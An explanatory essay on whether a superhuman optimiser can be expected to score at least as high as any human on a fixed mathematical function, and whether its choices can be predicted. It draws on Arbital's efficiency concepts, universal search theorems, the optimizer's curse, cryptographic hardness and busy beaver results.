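# Can a superhuman optimiser be expected to beat humans at maximising a fixed mathematical function, and can its choices be predicted?

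## What is a fixed function, and what is being claimed about superhuman optimisers?

Optimisation is the search for an input that makes a function's value as large, or as small, as possible. Engineers optimise when they look for the wing shape with the least drag, and a chess player does something similar when choosing a move. Computer programs now do much of this work, and people who write about advanced AI often reason about a program that would do it better than any human. They tend to expect that, given a fixed function, such a program will find an input that scores at least as high as any a person could suggest. They also tend to expect that nobody less capable than the program will be able to predict which input it will choose. The first expectation goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and the second to a rejection letter sent to a science-fiction writer. Informal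 versions of both leave out details that affect whether they are true.

### Functions, strings and scores

A string is a finite sequence of symbols. It can encode a number, a design, a computer program or a plan, so a function f that gives each allowed string s a score f(s) can represent a very wide range of tasks. The function is fixed if people settle the scoring rule in advance, each allowed string has exactly one score, and that score does not depend on who submits the string. A contest whose judges mark down machine-made entries does not use a fixed function. A prize for the entry least like all earlier entries does not use one either, because each new entry changes what the next one would score.

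As a small example, let the inputs be the thirty-two strings of five 0s and 1s, and let f count the places where two neighbouring symbols differ. Here are five of the strings.

| String s | Score f(s) |
|---|---|
| 00000 | 0 |
| 00110 | 2 |
| 01101 | 3 |
| 01010 | 4 |
| 10101 | 4 |

Five symbols make only four neighbouring pairs, so no string can score more than 4. "Optimum" can mean either this highest score or a string that reaches it, and here two strings reach it.

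An evaluator is the procedure that computes or estimates a string's score during a search. In the example, the evaluator just counts, which is quick and can be done without error. For a wing, it might be a computer simulation that takes hours and gets the drag slightly wrong. Chess is an extreme case. Suppose the string is a move in a given position, and its score is the result (win, draw or loss) if both sides play perfectly afterwards. The rules of chess fix that score, but for most positions nobody can compute it, so chess programs search using an estimate. Most of the examples in this literature come from chess and similar games, so they concern fixed functions that no player can fully compute.

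### The two claims

The matching claim is that if a person can name a string s, a superhuman optimiser that has not seen s will still output some string t with f(t) ≥ f(s). If H is the set of all strings that the people in question could come up with, the inequality must hold for every s in H, including the highest-scoring one. In the example, suppose a person's best attempt is 01101, which scores 3. The claim holds in this case if the system outputs any of the eight strings that score 3 or the two that score 4.

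Finding the optimum is a stronger condition, because it requires f(t) ≥ f(s) for every allowed string s, including those no human would ever think of. A system that finds the optimum satisfies the matching claim, but a system could outdo all of humanity and still score far below the best possible. *Superintelligent*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last updated in June 2016 on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, states that a superintelligence would still have limits and could not bring about every outcome one can describe. It compares a superintelligence to a supernova, which is very hot but not infinitely hot.

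Another mistake is to say that the system strictly beats people, f(t) > f(s). This is false if a person writes down 01010, since no string scores higher. It can also be false when neither people nor the system can find the optimum. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a landscape of scores that is flat except for one peak that no feasible computation can locate, and concedes that an advanced agent might do no better there than a human. The claim that the system at least matches people holds in both cases, but it has its own exceptions, such as a function that rewards a password only one person knows.

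The unpredictability claim is that an observer less capable than the system cannot say which t it will output. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the standard form: less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The usual reason is that anyone who could predict a better chess player's moves could play equally well by copying them. The principle does not cover simple tasks such as maximising the number of changes in a five-symbol string, where anyone can see that a competent system will output 01010 or 10101. Yampolskiy (2019) presents the unpredictability of AI as a formal impossibility result, but argues only that nobody can predict a smarter system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", so an occasional lucky guess would not refute the claim.

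The two claims are compatible because the confident forecast is about the number f(t), while the claim that forecasting is impossible is about the string t. Many strings may score above the same threshold. With five hundred symbols and a less transparent function, there could be billions of them, and an observer who is sure that the output will be among them may have almost no idea which it will be. Even where only one string reaches the optimum, an observer can understand the description "the string with the highest score" without being able to write the string down.

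*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives two examples of predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In the first, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict where the car will end up. This prediction depends on knowing that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans competently and knows the streets. The second example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, who had recently been the world's leading player, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability he gives to Kasparov winning. A reader replied that this was unremarkable, because anyone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the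 room's temperature without predicting when the heating will switch on. The reply is fair, and it supports the argument. There is no paradox in predicting a result without knowing the steps if one has good reason to think the process steers towards that result.

In what Arbital calls *Vingean uncertainty*, an observer who comes to think a system is more capable becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the outcome.

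### From subhuman to optimal

Arbital's *Superintelligent* divides performance on a class of problems into five levels. A subhuman system does worse than most humans. A par-human system does about as well as most humans, better in some respects and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system is better than every human by a significant margin, and an optimal system performs as well as any system could. "Superhuman" on its own is best kept for the strongly superhuman level, and it does not mean free of errors.

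Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* divides the range more finely and gives dated examples. Computer chess in 1966 could do nothing that a human master could not. By 1986 it was still clearly weaker than a master but could produce some surprises, just before 1996 it played like an exceptionally strong human, and by 2006 it always won. Computer draughts (checkers) had reached perfect play by 2007. These examples are illustrations more than measurements, and one of the later chess dates carries a request for readers to supply a citation.

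The grades do not always come in the same order. In tic-tac-toe, two competent players always draw, and a person can quickly learn to play perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than tie with such a person, so its play would be optimal without being superhuman, and the matching claim would hold with exact equality. Arbital adds that a system trying hard to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. Allowing sabotage would make it a different problem, with a larger set of allowed strings and no perfect strategy known to people.

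A superhuman system also doesn't have to be reliable in every position. A program may play well enough overall to astonish human masters and still have odd weak spots, where it makes moves they can see are wrong. A wide average margin therefore does not establish the matching claim, which concerns each function separately. Writers on the subject use a different concept for that claim.

### Efficiency

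Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much of what the agent prefers as the best strategy you can think of. If the strategies are strings and the agent prefers higher values of f, this gives the inequality f(t) ≥ f(s) again. This is the closest published idea to the matching claim, but it differs in two ways. The definition accepts expected results as well as actual ones, so an agent can count as efficient even if someone's lucky guess scores higher. It also refers to the agent's own preferences, so an efficient agent that does not care about f may have no reason to score well on it.

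The definition is mostly useful for ruling outputs out. Suppose someone expects an efficient maximiser to output x, and you can see that y would score higher. You can conclude that it probably will not output x, but not that it will output y, because there may be something better still that neither of you has thought of. According to *Superintelligent*, pointing to a policy π₁ for which, as far as anyone can see, E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁] refutes by default the assertion that a superintelligence with utility function U would follow π₀. Here E[U | π] is the utility one expects if the agent follows π. If the system does output x, then either y had a flaw you missed or x had a merit you missed.

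Professionals took some moves by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, for mistakes. An article published by the Future of Life Institute advises suspecting the professionals' judgement first. This advice is sound only to the extent that the program is efficient relative to professionals, because a program with weak spots may really have blundered.

Epistemic efficiency is the counterpart for beliefs. An agent is epistemically efficient, again relative to some people and a domain, if those people cannot predict the direction of its errors. Even a superintelligence might not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a human should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the system could use the same reasoning to find and correct the bias. Where the score of a string can only be estimated, outsiders could not predict that an epistemically efficient system would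 consistently overrate a particular kind of design.

Arbital's model here is the market in heavily traded shares. Prices can be badly wrong and can correct sharply, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over a month. Markets also show that one of the two kinds of efficiency can exist without the other, because a price is an estimate, not a choice between plans. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market and get a thorium reactor design that no engineer could improve. Companies do choose between plans, but often badly. A share price may jump when a firm dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that outsiders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but had no way to profit from correcting it.

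A claim of either kind of efficiency must specify the domain and the people it is relative to. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient, because that player won't find a better move however long they study the board. The Arbital page, when it was written, did not extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think. The finer scale puts chess programs at "somewhere around" efficiency by 2016, because human partners had stopped adding anything to their play. The two pages apply different tests, since advice that fails to help a program on average may still be right about a particular move.

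Efficiency relative to all of humanity in every domain is a very demanding property. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Arbital's page that people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that efficiency is enough for many interesting conclusions but necessary for almost none of them. The reply granted that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption", but defended it as something to expect given enough cognitive power. The matching claim is similarly demanding when it covers all functions and all people. It is much easier to defend and test when it is limited to a named class of functions and a named group.

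### Where the ideas came from

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from this passage and asks how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Good's definition is too strong for fixed functions, since nothing can far surpass a competent human at tic-tac-toe. Arbital treats "superintelligence" as the same concept but changes the definition so that optimal performance also qualifies.

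The idea that such a mind would be unpredictable came from fiction. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes a passage in which Vernor Vinge recalled that he never wrote the planned sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He had once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that an author should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

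Yudkowsky turned this into what he called Vinge's law, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can cheat a little by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, planting the tools for a solution in earlier chapters, or simply declaring that a clever-sounding plan works. With a fixed function, the author can't just declare that a plan works, because the function determines the plan's score.

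Vinge's principle extends the law from fictional characters to real agents. Yudkowsky had already worked through much of the reasoning in two posts from October 2008, *Belief in Intelligence* and *Expected Creative Surprises*. Although the principle bears Vinge's name, Yudkowsky was less pessimistic than Vinge, who had written that once minds greater than ours exist, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. Arbital's account of Vingean uncertainty explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves. For example, Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would be trying to win.

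## Why expect a superhuman optimiser to score at least as high as any human?

The four main arguments for the matching claim rest on the meaning of "superhuman", the breadth of the system's search, theorems about universal search algorithms, and the system's ability to correct its own mistakes. The argument from breadth is the strongest, although a real system can fail to meet the argument's conditions.

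### The argument from definition

A superhuman optimiser cannot lose to a person at maximising f, because if a person's string scored higher on f than anything the system outputs, the system would not be superhuman at maximising f. This argument assumes that "superhuman at f" means scoring at least as high as every human on f, and that the system is superhuman at f. These premises entail the conclusion only because anyone who accepts both has already accepted it. Arbital uses "superintelligent" in a similar way, so that the word already implies instrumental efficiency relative to humans.

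This definition is reasonable for a thought experiment, but it cannot show that anything meets it, just as defining a perfect lock as one that nobody can pick does not show that a locksmith can make one. Arbital says that people who discuss a superintelligence are probably assuming either that an intelligence explosion has happened or that a long period of progress has approached some limit. Both assumptions are claims about the world and need their own evidence.

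The argument also works only if the system is superhuman on f itself. Beating humans by a wide average margin on other tasks does not establish that. It is still unclear whether a system can match every human on f, and what would make it do so.

### The inclusion argument

Let H again be the set of strings that people would propose, and let C be the set of candidates that the system generates and scores. If C contains all of H, and the system returns the highest-scoring member t of C, then

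f(t) = max f over C ≥ max f over H.

This holds because adding candidates to a set can't lower the highest score in it.

For example, a delivery van has to start in one of ten towns, visit the other nine and return. A string lists the towns in order, and a shorter round trip scores higher. There are 181,440 different round trips, if a route and its reverse count as one. Three dispatchers propose routes of 412, 398 and 405 km. A laptop measures all 181,440 routes and picks the shortest. Its route cannot be longer than 398 km, however talented the dispatchers are, because any route they propose is among those it measured. If 398 km is the shortest possible, the laptop ties with the best dispatcher.

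The system can win without including every human proposal. If it misses the 398 km route, it still wins if it finds one of 390 km, but loses if its own best is 401 km. If it includes every human proposal, we can expect it to score at least as high as any human without knowing what else it will find.

The argument requires a usable evaluator, which the laptop has for distances but would not have for most chess positions. It also requires enough computation. Twenty towns have about 6 × 10^16 round trips, which would take about two years to check at a billion per second, and thirty towns would take about 140 trillion years. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter discusses this problem for an idealised agent with unlimited computation. The problem is trivial for such an agent, which can check every route internally and output the best one at its first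 attempt, but Hutter calls this solution unacceptable from a performance perspective.

The system only has to check the routes that people would propose, not every route. If eight billion people each proposed one route a second for eighty years, they would produce about 2 × 10^19 proposals, far fewer than the 4 × 10^30 round trips through thirty towns. But nobody has that list in advance, so to be sure of covering it, the system must be able to find any route that people could find through insight. Arbital explicitly requires that the agent be able to conceive of any useful strategy that humans can. Most disagreement about the inclusion argument should be about this premise. If people gave the system their proposals and it added them to C, inclusion would hold by construction, but the matching claim is about proposals that the system has not seen.

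The system needs the people's information too, including any secret password that the score depends on.

Finally, the system has to be trying to find the highest score. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example of an agent with a slightly different aim. There are two inputs, 0 and 1. Each has a score from 1 to 4, lower scores are better, and all sixteen possible functions are equally likely. The agent learns a score only by submitting an input, and it always submits the input with the best expected score on the next turn. It submits 0 and gets 2. The expected score of the other input is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5, so the agent keeps submitting 0 forever. It has unlimited turns and only one other input to check, but its objective gives it no reason to explore. A person who submits input 1 once has a one-in-four chance of getting a score of 1, which beats the agent's 2.

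### Expected scores and realised scores

Often a system can only estimate scores. Suppose it picks the string t with the highest expected score given all the information it has. Then E[f(t)] ≥ E[f(s)] for any string s chosen by a person with no additional information, where E is the average over the possibilities that remain open. The actual score f(t) can still be lower than f(s).

Suppose design A will certainly score 70, while design B will score 80 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B's expected score is 48, so the system submits A, which averages 22 points more. That is the right choice if the aim is a high score, but a person who submits B will beat the system six times out of ten.

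The number of people also matters. Suppose someone flips a coin twenty times, hides the results, and gives each guess one point for every flip it gets right. Every possible guess has an expected score of 10, which no amount of intelligence can improve. If a million people guess at random, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of them gets all twenty right. The system, with one guess, will probably score near 10. The matching claim covers every string in H, so it fails here for realised scores. But if an observer picks one of the people before the reveal, the system's expected score will be at least as high as that person's.

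Even this weaker guarantee requires the system to use its estimates properly. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because this tends to select options whose estimates are too high. *Optimizer's curse*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their illustration. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

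The system loses nothing in that example because the three options are equally good. But the same effect can defeat the inclusion argument when the system searches more widely than the person. Suppose a person considers one design, which is worth 1. The system considers that design and a thousand others worth 0, and its estimates have the same errors as before. The highest of the thousand estimates will average about 3.2, so the system will almost always submit a design worth 0 and score below the person, even though the person's design was on its list.

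To avoid this, the system must account for how rare good designs are and how noisy its estimates are. It should give little weight to a reading of 3.2 if nearly all designs are worthless. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's goal, and distinguishes accurately estimating the winner's value from achieving low regret, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one. The matching claim depends on regret. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate could make the forecast of the winner's value accurate, but the system would still submit the same worthless design.

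### Guarantees from universal search

The inclusion argument requires a system that can reach anything people can think of. Universal search does this by running every possible program, including any that captures how people come up with their ideas. Leonid Levin published the first such algorithm in 1973. Levin (2022) recalled in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had found the algorithm's optimality too abstract to be of much interest.

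Levin's search solves inversion problems. Given a function g that a computer can evaluate quickly and a target x, it looks for a y such that g(y) = x. Maximisation fits this form if one asks for a string that scores at least some threshold, because a quick evaluator can check whether a string reaches it. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the following version of the search.

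1. Write every program in binary, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. A program of length l gets a share 2^(−l) of the running time, and the code ensures that the shares add up to at most 1.
2. Start with a total budget of T = 2 steps.
3. Run each program of length up to log₂ T for T × 2^(−l) steps, and check whatever it outputs.
4. If an output passes the check, stop. Otherwise double T and go back to step 3.

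Suppose a three-bit program would solve the problem in ten steps, including the check. It gets an eighth of each round's budget, T. When T is 64, it runs for eight steps and does not finish, but when T is 128, it has sixteen steps and finishes. All the rounds together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 254 steps, compared with ten for someone who knew which program to run.

In general, if the successful program has length l and needs t* steps, Chedid bounds the total time by 2^(l+1) × t*, using a proof by Ray Solomonoff. The proof assumes that the program uses all the time allotted to it in the last round. If it finishes early, as in the example, the bound can double. The factor does not grow with the size of the problem, so theorists call the search optimal up to a constant.

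The constant is enormous, though, because it doubles with each extra bit of program length. For a 100-bit program, about as long as twelve typed characters, the constant is 2^100, or roughly 10^30. If the program takes one second to run, the search could take 4 × 10^22 years. For a one-kilobyte program, the constant has more than two thousand digits.

Levin suspects that the constants can be much smaller than this. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so Levin thinks brains must contain "quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms". For a machine to do the same, its programming language would have to waste almost no bits, and Levin admits it is only a feeling that brains have such a language. Nobody knows whether any algorithm for the hardest search problems of this kind is so good that it couldn't be sped up tenfold, even on some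 infinite set of cases. Mathematicians' success is also weak evidence about search from scratch, because they start with techniques that took centuries to accumulate.

Such knowledge reduces the work exponentially. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a blind search for the one n-bit string that a program accepts. If the searcher already knows k of the bits, at most 2^(n−k) tests remain. For n = 100, that is about 10^30 tests with no known bits and about a billion with seventy, which a fast computer could finish in a second or so. Sunehag calls the ability to do well with little work "grasp" and reaching the same result through heavy computation "grind". Even the heaviest computation in recent AI is tiny by Levin's standard. Sunehag cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that about 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with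 some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output.

Solomonoff proposed adding knowledge to Levin's search by letting new programs refer to solutions of earlier problems. A reference is much shorter than the solution, so the exponent shrinks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) describes an adaptive version that changes the weights of programs between problems. Each search is optimal for the current weights, but the theorem does not cover the changes to the weights, which are supposed to make the search fast and may not be optimal.

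Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the multiplying factor to five, under certain conditions. The user supplies any correct specification of the problem, for example a hopelessly slow program that checks every string. The algorithm spends 10% of its time listing formal proofs, looking for one which shows that some program p always gives the same output as the specification and that p's running time never exceeds a bound t_p. Another 10% goes on calculating these bounds for the input x. The remaining 80% goes on running the program with the lowest bound found so far. The total time is at most

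5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. If the bound is quick to calculate, then on large enough inputs the algorithm is only about five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof.

The exponential factor is now in the constants. If the proof is L bits long, c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term of order L². Even for a 100-bit proof, the first part is about 10^32, and useful proofs of correctness are much longer than that. Hutter warns that theorists' notation would treat 10^42 as just another constant. Chedid claims to replace these constants with a factor that grows only as the square of the proof's length. But Chedid's algorithm does not reach a proof of length L until its budget is at least 2^L, and the derivation assumes that this happens before t_p(x) steps have passed. The exponential factor therefore remains for any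 input that the fast program could handle in a reasonable time.

Hutter's theorem also covers only methods with proofs. A dispatcher who finds good routes by instinct has no proof that the method works, so the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will be nearly as fast as the dispatcher. For exact travelling-salesman programs that lack a good, easily computed time bound, Hutter concedes that a huge multiplying factor remains.

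AIXItl, a third construction, extends the approach to agents in unknown environments. It is a computable version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises expected reward over all computable environments but which no computer can run exactly. The designer sets a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per turn and a proof length. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. AIXItl first searches all strings of the chosen proof length for proofs that a program's estimate never exceeds the true expected reward under AIXI's assumptions. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and discards any longer than l. On each turn it runs the remaining programs, sets the estimate to zero for any that overrun t, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

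Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits. Each turn takes time of order 2^l × t, so the slowdown for 100-bit programs is again about 10^30, and checking the proofs beforehand usually takes even more computation. The guarantee also covers only provable claims of expected reward, so a program that chooses very well but cannot justify its choices could do better than AIXItl in practice. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) extends the approach to a broader class of environments, but one of its agents has to simulate the environment many times on every turn. Hutter wrote in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000) that the work had moved the problem of AI to a different level, by reducing it to questions about computation, without solving it.

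These results answer, at least in principle, the question about existence that the definitional argument left open. If human invention is a computation (which the physicist Roger Penrose, among others, has denied), f is quick to check, and time is unlimited, then a known algorithm will match any string a person can produce. It will even find the secret password eventually, because one of the programs it runs prints the password. But the guarantee has almost no bearing on real machines, which don't have time for such a search and don't need to work that way.

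### The argument from self-correction

The fourth argument builds on the reasoning behind epistemic efficiency, that a system could find and correct any bias people can see in its estimates. A comment under Arbital's page on efficiency turns this into a proof with two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. Superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in their own predictions.

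Suppose people can predict an error in a superintelligence's estimates on some task. By premise 2, the superintelligence can predict it too, and by premise 1 it would already have removed it. This is a contradiction, so people cannot predict any such error, and the system is epistemically efficient at every task. (The comment actually ends by concluding that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", which is the reverse of what it set out to prove and presumably a slip.)

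Premise 2 assumes the conclusion, because it amounts to the claim that the system already predicts its own errors at least as well as people do in every domain. Someone who doubts that the system is efficient at forecasting, say, the cost of bridges has no reason to grant that it is better than engineers at spotting mistakes in those forecasts. The words "by definition" also repeat the argument from definition.

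Arbital's page gives a more informative premise, which is that the agent can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a person or institution uses. If people can consider a true hypothesis that the system cannot, they may be able to predict the system's errors. This is the inclusion argument applied to hypotheses instead of strings, and it needs similar conditions. Premise 1 can also fail. A system might detect a bias in its estimates but not correct it, because it lacks the time or because its training rewarded the biased answer.

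Even if the proof were sound, it would show only that people cannot predict errors in the system's estimates. To score at least as high as any human, the system also has to produce a good string. Suppose a system's routes through a thousand towns are usually about 3% longer than the shortest possible route, and both the system and the dispatchers know this. The system can easily correct its estimate of the shortest distance. But to shorten the route, it has to find a better order for the towns, which it can't work out just from knowing that the route is about 3% too long.

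## On which functions can a human still score higher?

A system can have an exact test for a better string and still have no practical way to find such a string. Cryptographers rely on this, and anyone can use cryptographic tools to set a contest that a far more capable system will almost certainly lose.

### Functions built around an answer

SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns any string into 256 bits, called the string's hash. The same string always gives the same hash, and a computer can calculate one in about a millionth of a second. Suppose a person picks 256 bits at random, calculates their hash h and publishes it. The person then defines f(s) as 1 if s hashes to h and 0 if it does not. This is a fixed function because each string gets the same score whoever submits it. The person submits the original string and scores 1 at once. Nobody knows a practical way for anyone else to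 find a string that scores 1 faster than by guessing. Each guess has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of success, so guessing would take on the order of 10^77 tries, or about 4 × 10^51 years at a billion billion tries a second.

The secret password was a weaker exception because the system lost for lack of information. Here h is public, and anyone with unlimited computing power could try strings until one hashed to h. The system has all the information it needs but can't compute an answer in time.

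SHA-256 is meant to behave like a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplication is probably another example. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quicker than recovering the two factors from 8,633, and for primes hundreds of digits long, no published method of recovering them is practical on ordinary computers. Formally, g is one-way if a computer can calculate g(x) in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the length of x, but every algorithm that fast, given g(x) for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. "Negligible" means that for every k, the chance is below 1/n^k once n, the length of x, is large enough.

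Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. That question has been open for more than fifty years. Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not be enough, because it would concern the hardest cases of a problem, while a one-way function has to be hard to reverse for typical inputs. The evidence for SHA-256 is that cryptographers have tried to reverse it for more than twenty years and failed. But if one-way functions exist, no system with a realistic amount of computation can satisfy the matching claim on every function that can be evaluated quickly.

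A problem has a planted solution if its author chose the solution first and built the problem around it. The person wins the hash contest only because they planted the solution. If they had picked h at random, without hashing anything, they would have to search too. Both sides would then almost certainly score 0, and the matching claim would hold as a tie. The win is not evidence of greater ability, because the system could plant its own solution and every human would lose to it.

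Planted solutions also arise outside contests. If a hash appears in a document before the random string it came from, the writer computed the hash from the string. A program that has to predict the document from the top must recover the string from the hash, which is much harder. Someone who generates a private key and publishes the matching public key has also planted a solution, and much of the internet's security depends on nobody else finding it.

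### Functions without structure

When many people guess, one of them can also win without knowing anything about the function in advance. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (David Wolpert and William Macready, 1997) proves that all search methods do equally well on average after the same number of tests, if there are finitely many strings and possible scores, every possible function is equally likely, and no method tests the same string twice. Each method then has the same probability of having seen any particular sequence of scores. This is because the scores already seen carry no information about the rest, so it makes no difference which string a method tests next.

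The same reasoning applies if exactly one of 2^20 strings (about a million) scores 1, the rest score 0, and each string is equally likely to be the winner. A system that can test 1,000 strings has about a 0.1% chance of finding the winner, however intelligent it is. If 10,000 people each make one guess, all different, there is about a 1% chance that one of them finds it.

The system is a thousand times as likely to succeed as any one member of the crowd, but the chance that at least one member succeeds is ten times the system's. As in the coin-guessing example, to do at least as well as "any human", the system has to match the luckiest member of the crowd. In this example, the claim fails about 1% of the time. In nearly all other cases, both sides tie at 0.

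With 10,000 tests, the system would have the same chance as the crowd, but the crowd could still win because the two might test different strings. To be certain of at least matching the crowd's score, the system would have to test every string the crowd guessed, as the inclusion argument requires.

The no-free-lunch theorems have little bearing on most practical problems, because they average over functions that hardly anyone could write down. Nearly all the ways of assigning 0 or 1 to those million strings can't be described in much less space than the full list of scores, which takes 128 kilobytes. For strings of 256 bits, the list would have about 10^77 entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. The functions people care about, such as the length of a route or the drag on a wing, follow short rules, and similar strings often have similar scores, so a good method can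 learn from the scores it has seen. But a short rule does not guarantee this. SHA-256 takes a few pages to describe, yet as far as anyone knows, searching for a string with a given hash is no easier than searching a random list.

### Scores that nobody can compute

For some fixed functions, no program can compute the score of every input. In 1962, Tibor Radó introduced a simple example based on Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with n states has an instruction table with n rows. Each machine with n states and two symbols starts on a blank tape, and its score is the number of steps it takes before halting, or 0 if it never halts. The highest score for a given n is the busy beaver number S(n).

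*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains why no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. With such an algorithm, we could tell whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all machines. Scoring individual machines is difficult for the same reason. Running a machine that halts will eventually reveal its score, but running a machine, however long, cannot show that it will never halt.

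People can still work out particular values of the busy beaver function, which gives the longest run of any halting machine with a given number of states. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1983, the winner of a competition in Dortmund found a five-state machine that ran for 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that ran for 47,176,870. Allen Brady, who had published the proof of the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum. An online collaboration proved it in 2024 and checked the proof with the software Coq. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, thirteen of which needed individual proofs that they never halt. A superhuman optimiser asked for the longest-running five-state machine can therefore only tie with Marxen and Buntrock.

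The six-state search is still open. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor called mxdys found the current champion in June 2025, a machine that runs for more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.1)) steps, where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reported that writing out such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible. On 30 October 2026, 1,303 machines remained undecided, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one.

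AI systems are helping to shorten the list of unsolved machines. The August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), counted 65 machines solved that month, and a draft of the September issue (2026) noted a clear further rise, due largely to AI solvers. But some of the remaining machines seem fundamentally harder. Whether the machine Antihydra halts depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and keep applying one rule, halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have failed to prove that conjecture since the 1930s. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that found and formally proved rules for the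 behaviour of eleven six-state machines. The rules cover many steps at once, but nobody yet knows whether the machines halt.

With more states, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to determine S. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that halts only if those axioms contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, no proof from them can establish the value of S(748), so even a system that could derive all their consequences could not prove that it had found the best 748-state machine.

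None of this favours people, who can't determine whether the same machines halt either (unless brains can do something that no algorithm can). A person could still win by luck, by submitting an undecided machine that eventually halts and runs for longer than the system's choice. It might then be impossible to establish who had won.

### How much protection hardness gives

A problem's mathematical hardness seldom stops machines from beating people at it in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues this against critics who infer from complexity theory that AI could be only slightly better than humans at important tasks. The theorems they rely on usually concern methods that must find the exact optimum even in the worst case. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is hard in this sense, but programs that avoid checking every route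 have found the exact solution for one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

The theorems also leave out constant factors, so one system can be a million times faster than another even when the difficulty grows equally steeply for both. The theorems limit people as well as machines. The essay quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, without being able to solve every hard problem quickly.

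This reply works well for functions like route length, where a string close to the optimum scores almost as well and typical cases are easier than the worst. It doesn't work for the hash contest, because a string with 255 of the 256 bits right still scores 0. A machine a million times faster would still need as long as the original machine takes to make 10^71 guesses, instead of 10^77. The essay notes that real attackers often ignore the mathematics and target the computers and people that hold the secret. A system that obtained the string this way would match the person's score, but by getting the person's information rather than by searching better.

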